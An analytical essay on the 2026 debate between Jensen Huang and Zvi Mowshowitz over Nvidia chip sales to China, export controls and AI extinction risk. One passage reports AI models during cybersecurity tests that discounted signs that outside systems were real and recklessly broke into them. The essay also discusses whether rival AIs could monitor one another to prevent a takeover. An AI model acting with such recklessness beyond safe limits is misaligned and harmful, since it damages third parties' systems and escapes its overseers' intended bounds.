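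Chinese officials were considering letting companies buy about 200,000 H200s, less than half of what the companies had asked for, according to Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*. The chips were for training, and Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. Analysts told Feng (2026, *Game-changer?*) that the government meant to ease the training bottleneck temporarily and still aimed for self-sufficiency.

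This is close to what Mowshowitz had predicted. Beijing let in foreign chips for the job that Chinese chips do worst, and kept the rest of the market for its own producers. The exception also counts against Huang's claim that China has plenty of compute, because a government so keen to keep Nvidia out would hardly have allowed it without a shortage.

In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

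By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, two unnamed people said in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Even at $20,000 each, those chips would be worth $12 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Either Nvidia had not recorded most of the stockpile as Chinese sales in that quarter, or the estimate is too high.

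Prices on the mainland reflect the shortage there. One person told Reuters, whose story AsiaOne carried, that sellers wanted more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers who had all the Chinese chips they needed wouldn't pay that. This supports Mowshowitz's view that Nvidia's chips would mostly add to Huawei's rather than replace them, at least for now.

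Chinese companies also ordered whatever else Nvidia was allowed to sell. In October, BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that the three companies had ordered over three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with the controls. Stan (2026) wrote in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 percent of the orders. A later report, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, put the orders at $70 billion and the share Nvidia could fill at 1 percent.

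Buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need, so these totals probably overstate demand. But even a tenth of these orders would show that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips after four years of export controls. Huang can fairly say that these companies would buy American chips if both governments let them. Nvidia's trouble filling the orders supports Mowshowitz, who has consistently said that the company's sales are limited by supply rather than demand.

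### Would Beijing have turned away from Nvidia anyway?

China wanted its own chips long before the export controls of 2022. The government made self-sufficiency in chips a goal in its 2015 plan *Made in China 2025*, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. But Beijing let Nvidia dominate the Chinese market for years and only began to push buyers away from Nvidia after the controls. Before the controls, Chinese leaders could treat a cut-off as a remote possibility. The controls probably made them move faster, though nobody can say by how much without knowing what China would have done otherwise.

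Nvidia's market share doesn't show whether the export controls or Beijing's own plans turned China away from Nvidia either. Huang put the share at 50 percent in May 2025 and at zero that October. Fadilpasic (2026), in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, still called it "nearly zero" in September 2026. While the share was collapsing, Washington first stopped sales of the H20 and Beijing then discouraged companies from buying it, so both governments contributed to the fall. Huawei's growing sales are even weaker evidence. Huawei can sell nearly every chip it makes, so its sales would have grown in either case.

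The two men's dispute about the past has limited bearing on policy. Even if Huang is right that the controls pushed China towards Huawei, selling chips again wouldn't necessarily bring China back. In 2026 Washington licensed a chip better than anything China could make, and Beijing rationed it even though Chinese companies wanted it badly. That is strong evidence against selling chips as a way to keep China dependent, even if a more open policy in 2022 would have kept it dependent for longer.

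Nvidia's latest decision is harder to interpret. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company also left Chinese data centre revenue out of its forecast. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of "national security dynamics" that were changing the market.

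Nvidia had announced Huang's resignation as chief executive the week before. He faced allegations of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* linked the allegations to greater scrutiny of the company's sales to China. Nvidia may have stopped selling the chips because Beijing wouldn't let them in, because of the pressure in Washington, or both, so the halt is weak evidence about what Beijing wants.

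Chinese companies may also find it harder to use Nvidia chips abroad, where most of their licensed H200s were supposed to stay. On 15 November BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the export controls, released a rule on remote access through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster, advanced chips have needed a licence since 19 November if they go into data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. If Washington enforces the rule and Beijing still won't admit the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, Beijing will be accepting a worse shortage for the sake of self-sufficiency, as Mowshowitz would expect. If Beijing lets them in, it will have found Chinese companies' demand for Nvidia chips harder to resist than he thought.

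## Forecasts and interests: AI doom and what Nvidia stands to gain

Mowshowitz's fears about AI go beyond China. He thinks that developers may soon build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and that none of them has a credible plan to stop it from killing everyone. Huang calls this science fiction and wants Washington to stop basing policy on it.

### Huang's case against AI doom

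Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI could wipe out about half of entry-level office jobs within five years. That June, at the VivaTech trade show in Paris, Huang said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says. According to Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*, Huang accused Amodei of thinking AI is so scary and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. Huang said safe development happens in the open, not "in a dark room."

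Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this, and that he wanted a national transparency standard that would bind Anthropic too. Such a standard would partly address Huang's complaint about AI being developed in a dark room, so the two men were closer on this point than they sounded. The dispute continued, however, and by August Amodei was calling the charge that he wants to control the industry an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*).

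Huang explained his reasoning further that December on Joe Rogan's podcast, which Ticong (2025) summarises in *AI Isn’t Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia’s CEO Tells Rogan*. He called an AI takeover "extremely unlikely". Models had become "100 times more capable", he said, but developers were using the extra power to make them reason, check their answers and do more research when unsure. He also said that no system could get far ahead of the rest, because progress moves "a click ahead, not a galaxy ahead", and that powerful AIs would monitor one another, much as security teams now share fixes for new attacks.

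The point about accuracy has little to do with a takeover. A model that checks its work makes fewer mistakes, including on tasks its makers would object to. The point about rivals is stronger, because a misbehaving system would have difficulty beating many others of similar ability. But the others would have to be trustworthy, and companies that train their models in similar ways could easily give them all the same fault.

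Huang also told Rogan that he wasn't sure where AI would lead and didn't think anybody knew. That is hard to reconcile with how confident he sounds elsewhere. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Man Behind the World’s Most Coveted Microchip* (2025) reports that his biographer, Stephen Witt, found that Huang sees zero risk in developing superintelligence.

In January 2026, looking back at 2025 on the podcast No Priors, Huang said that "very well-respected people" had "done a lot of damage" with an end-of-the-world narrative, according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'*. But he thought it "too simplistic" to dismiss either side entirely. He saw "god AI", an all-powerful system, as a remote prospect. He also argued that doom talk scares off the investment that would make AI safer, and that companies asking for regulation are serving themselves.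 The investment claim is doubtful because worry about AI can also bring money into safety work. Amodei and others, for example, reportedly left OpenAI partly over its safety culture and founded Anthropic.

By July 2026 Huang had dropped the qualification. He told Axios that the end of humanity was "complete nonsense", and used the same words about AI destroying half of American jobs. In Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, he also urged policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives and not to restrict AI because of scenarios that have not happened. The second piece of advice is sensible for most technologies, because people can learn from the first accidents. Nobody could learn from extinction, though smaller accidents might give some warning.

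In April 2026, Huang told Patel that an AI agent "running around with nobody watching after it" was a "kind of insane" idea, and Mowshowitz answered that such agents already existed. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted signs that the systems were real and carried on recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

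Mowshowitz was right that capable agents already run without enough supervision. The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction, because the models were working on hacking tasks people had given them, and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they did.

### Doomers and radiologists

Mowshowitz calls "doomer" a slur that lets Huang dismiss anyone who worries about any harm from AI by associating them with everyone else who does. Someone can expect AI to replace translators without thinking it will kill anybody, and the evidence for the two claims is quite different.

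Huang's favourite example is radiology. He told Patel that "doomers" warned people ten years ago not to become radiologists, and that there is now a shortage of radiologists. He makes the same argument about software engineers. *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026) reports his broader complaint that apocalyptic warnings can create shortages of critical workers. Linking the radiology warning to "doomers" has some basis, since the best-known version came in 2016 from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now also warns of extinction.

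Mowshowitz replied that Huang had confused the worry that AI will put most people out of work with the worry that it will shrink a particular profession. Huang began with the first and then talked only about the second. On radiology, Mowshowitz argued that the forecasters had been right about the technology, since AI had become superhuman at reading images. He said this raised demand for scans, but AI could not do the rest of a radiologist's job. He argued that the field was now short of people because young doctors with forty-year careers ahead of them had avoided it, expecting it to shrink eventually. He also blamed rules that reserve tasks for radiologists.

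A reader who seemed to know the field wrote that none of this was true. The reader said AI is useful for a handful of diagnoses, such as spotting lung nodules, but about 90 percent of a radiologist's work has not changed in eight years. Demand rose because other doctors ordered more scans. The number of doctors entering radiology training went up every year from 2020 to 2025.

If the reader is right, both Mowshowitz and Huang got their facts wrong. Warnings about AI can hardly have caused a shortage by scaring doctors away from radiology if more of them chose it each year. The failed forecast about this one profession is a good reason to distrust confident dates for job losses, but it has almost no bearing on whether people could control a superintelligence.

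Mowshowitz agrees with Huang that scaring Americans away from useful AI would be a "massive mistake", but he doesn't think people like himself are causing it. He says the public dislikes AI mostly because of job losses, deepfakes, low-quality content and environmental damage. In his view, people also worry about extinction, often without being asked, but it matters much less to them. He refers to data on this but doesn't give any. If he is right, Huang should worry more about forecasts like Amodei's on office jobs than about talk of extinction. Huang has often disputed those forecasts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) quotes him as saying that mass job losses would come only if "the world runs out of ideas".

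### Promises that nobody can check

When Patel asked what would happen if China had a model as good at hacking as Mythos, Huang proposed talks to agree that neither country would use AI that way. Mowshowitz supports talks with China and calls an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command a clearly good first step, but he thinks a promise not to use AI for cyberattacks would be worthless.

A ban on AI in nuclear command concerns a few governments and weapons that already exist, but a ban on AI hacking would have to cover everyone who can run a capable model. Beijing would have to keep its word, which Mowshowitz says it has often failed to do on cyberattacks, and police its own companies and citizens. Even then, North Korea could use Chinese models without having promised anything, because Chinese companies release many of them for anyone to download. Mowshowitz concludes that it is easier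 to agree that nobody will build a dangerous capability than to agree that nobody will misuse it.

Chip sales are connected to catastrophic risk partly because a government can count chips and limit who gets them, but can't easily see what a model is doing. Compute also determines how many copies of a model can run at once. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that China running a million offensive AI agents would be very different from China running a thousand.

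Patel compared compute to enriched uranium. Huang called the analogy "lousy" but didn't say what was wrong with it. Huang could have said that highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses and compute has thousands, so the world would lose far more by restricting compute. That is a good argument against strict limits, but it doesn't show that limits would fail to reduce the danger.

### Do views on chips follow from views on superintelligence?

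Sriram Krishnan, who has advised the Trump White House on AI, claimed that one could predict everybody's reaction to the Patel interview from whether they expected the leading AI companies to reach superintelligence within a few years. Those who did would side with Patel, and everyone else would lean towards Huang.

Mowshowitz partly agrees. He thinks Huang's case is completely unconvincing to anyone who finds superintelligence plausible within about ten years. Others should be more receptive to Huang, he says, but should still reject his argument because compute will matter for economic growth and national security even without superintelligence. Dean Ball, a policy writer who calls himself an accelerationist (someone who wants AI to advance quickly), similarly argued that Mythos had already shown that AI matters strategically, so nobody needed to believe in anything more exotic.

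Mowshowitz thinks Huang's arguments are strong only for someone who believes it won't matter much who has the compute or whose models people use. He adds that anyone who believes this should bet against Nvidia's shares, but that doesn't follow. Huang compares AI to electricity and memory chips, which made a lot of money without giving lasting power to whichever country had the most. Someone could expect the same of AI, buy Nvidia shares and still favour selling chips to China.

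Huang doesn't fit Krishnan's pattern very neatly. Axios' *AI+* (2025) reported that he and Amodei both expected AI smarter than humans soon, but they disagree about what it would do. Mowshowitz doubts that Huang has really absorbed the idea that such AI could arrive soon, and cites Huang's admission that he failed to invest in Anthropic early because he didn't understand how much compute it would need.

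One can therefore support the export controls without believing in superintelligence, but that belief affects how much commercial loss they justify. If the controls could delay China by a few years, and superintelligence might arrive in that time, almost any commercial loss looks small.

### Could the controls make a catastrophe likelier?

Someone who fears extinction from AI could still oppose the export controls. The controls signal to Beijing that America means to win, which may lead Chinese leaders to spend more on AI and put less trust in American offers on safety. Mowshowitz expects selling the chips to China to do more harm than the controls, because with equal compute both sides would develop AI more hastily. A company with a long lead can pause for six months to test a worrying model, but a company only two months ahead would lose its lead by doing so.

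But a lead only helps if the leader uses it to be careful, and American companies are also racing one another. Mowshowitz knows this. When Huang said America was racing as fast as it could, Mowshowitz replied that more compute would make it faster, but added that he wasn't saying America should race. He is less careful in his appeals to the White House. There he accepts the goal of beating China, and an official could easily take away the argument for having a lead without the argument for using it to go slowly.

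The argument about Taiwan is harder for Mowshowitz to answer. TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips there, and a war would probably stop production. One of his readers suggested that ASML, the Dutch company that supplies the chipmaking machines, could disable them remotely. An invasion would cut off China's supply if it can buy the chips, but if it can't, it has less to lose and the United States would lose far more. Another reader added that a government which believes AI will decide the future, and that it is falling behind, has a strong motive to start a war that could turn nuclear. The same reader thought that several advanced AIs appearing at once would make it harder for any single one to take over, which is close to what Huang told Rogan.

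The more important AI is, the stronger that motive becomes, so Mowshowitz's own premises strengthen the objection. One reply is that Beijing wants Taiwan for reasons of ideology and public feeling that have nothing to do with AI. Another is that chip sales can only discourage a war if China comes to depend on the chips, and Beijing spent 2026 keeping most of the H200s out. The sales Washington approved therefore probably did little for peace. Large, reliable sales over many years might do more, but they would also give China the compute that Mowshowitz most wants to deny it.

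### What each side stands to gain

Huang's interest looks obvious, but Nvidia had little to gain at first from the H200 decision. CNBC's analysis at the time expected it to bring in about $3.5 billion a quarter. The US government was to take 25 percent, and Patel put Nvidia's profit margins at 70 percent. Nvidia would therefore have kept roughly

$3.5 billion × (0.70 − 0.25) ≈ $1.6 billion

a quarter, less than 3 percent of the $60 billion in quarterly profits that Patel mentioned. Even that assumes the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. Nvidia was selling everything it could make, so if American buyers would have paid the same price for the same production capacity, selling to China would have cost it about $0.9 billion a quarter, the government's share.

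Nvidia's shares rose by about 1.3 percent on the announcement and lost half of that gain within a day. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the sales might stay small, but he also listed other explanations, including that investors had expected the decision or thought the 25 percent cut too large. Investors who doubted that Beijing would let many chips in turned out to be right. The small rise is therefore weak evidence of what Nvidia would earn from an open Chinese market. Later reports of $70 billion in Chinese orders suggest that it could earn a great deal once it had chips to spare, even if buyers inflated those orders.

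Anthropic has interests too, since limits on Chinese compute hold back its Chinese competitors, and rules that a large company can easily meet may burden smaller ones. Huang told Axios that some companies hope for regulations "to their advantage". In *AI #120*, his roundup of 12 June 2025, Mowshowitz defended Amodei for asking Congress only to require the basic transparency that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already practised. The request is modest for someone who fears extinction, and it would require almost no change from Anthropic, as Amodei's critics noticed. Still, Nvidia is a major supplier to Anthropic and profits when Anthropic grows, so commercial rivalry can't explain the whole quarrel.

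Mowshowitz discloses that he owns Nvidia shares, though not how many. If sales to China help the share price, he is arguing against his own financial interest, though the market's reaction suggests only slightly. Rapid AI growth, which he fears, should raise the value of his shares more than sales to China would.

### Bounded distrust

Mowshowitz reads Huang by what he calls the rules of "bounded distrust", which start with working out which kinds of false statement a speaker will and won't make. He says Elon Musk sometimes knowingly says false things, while Huang generally avoids factual claims that others can prove false, however self-serving his arguments. A listener can therefore usually accept Huang's figures but should check whether they support his conclusion. The listener should believe Huang much less about things no outsider can verify, such as how Nvidia decides which customers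 get scarce chips.

Mowshowitz discounts Huang's praise of Nvidia's relationship with TSMC because Huang would say the same thing if it weren't true. The same test can be applied to Huang's claim that China has plenty of compute. If he were 95 percent likely to say this if it were true and 90 percent likely if it were false, hearing it should move someone who began at even odds only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent. Huang's admission that he misjudged Anthropic deserves more weight, since he had less reason to make it up.

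The test is useful for testimony, where the listener has to rely on the speaker, but it can't refute an argument. Huang's claim that China could make up for weak chips with cheap power would be wrong even if a disinterested professor had made it, because China doesn't have enough chips. His point about software lock-in would be just as good if he had no stake in Nvidia. Mowshowitz mostly answers the arguments themselves, but he also writes that Huang cares only about sales and is pretending not to understand the objections. Mowshowitz can't know either of these things, and his case doesn't depend on them.

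Like money, pressure to conform can bias a debate. Ball thought Huang had mostly failed to make his case, but Ball also called the agreement on export controls in AI policy circles a harmful "monoculture". He wrote that for a young researcher it is "almost impossible to be taken seriously unless you are pro export controls".

Mowshowitz answered that a debate should look one-sided when one side just wants to make money at everyone else's expense. He wants to hear any good arguments against the controls, but he hasn't heard one. If Ball is right, though, the people best placed to find such arguments have a reason to keep quiet, so Mowshowitz overestimates how strongly their silence suggests that no good arguments exist. Nvidia can afford to pay for a better case, but the argument about Taiwan, probably the most serious one Mowshowitz has faced, came from his own readers.
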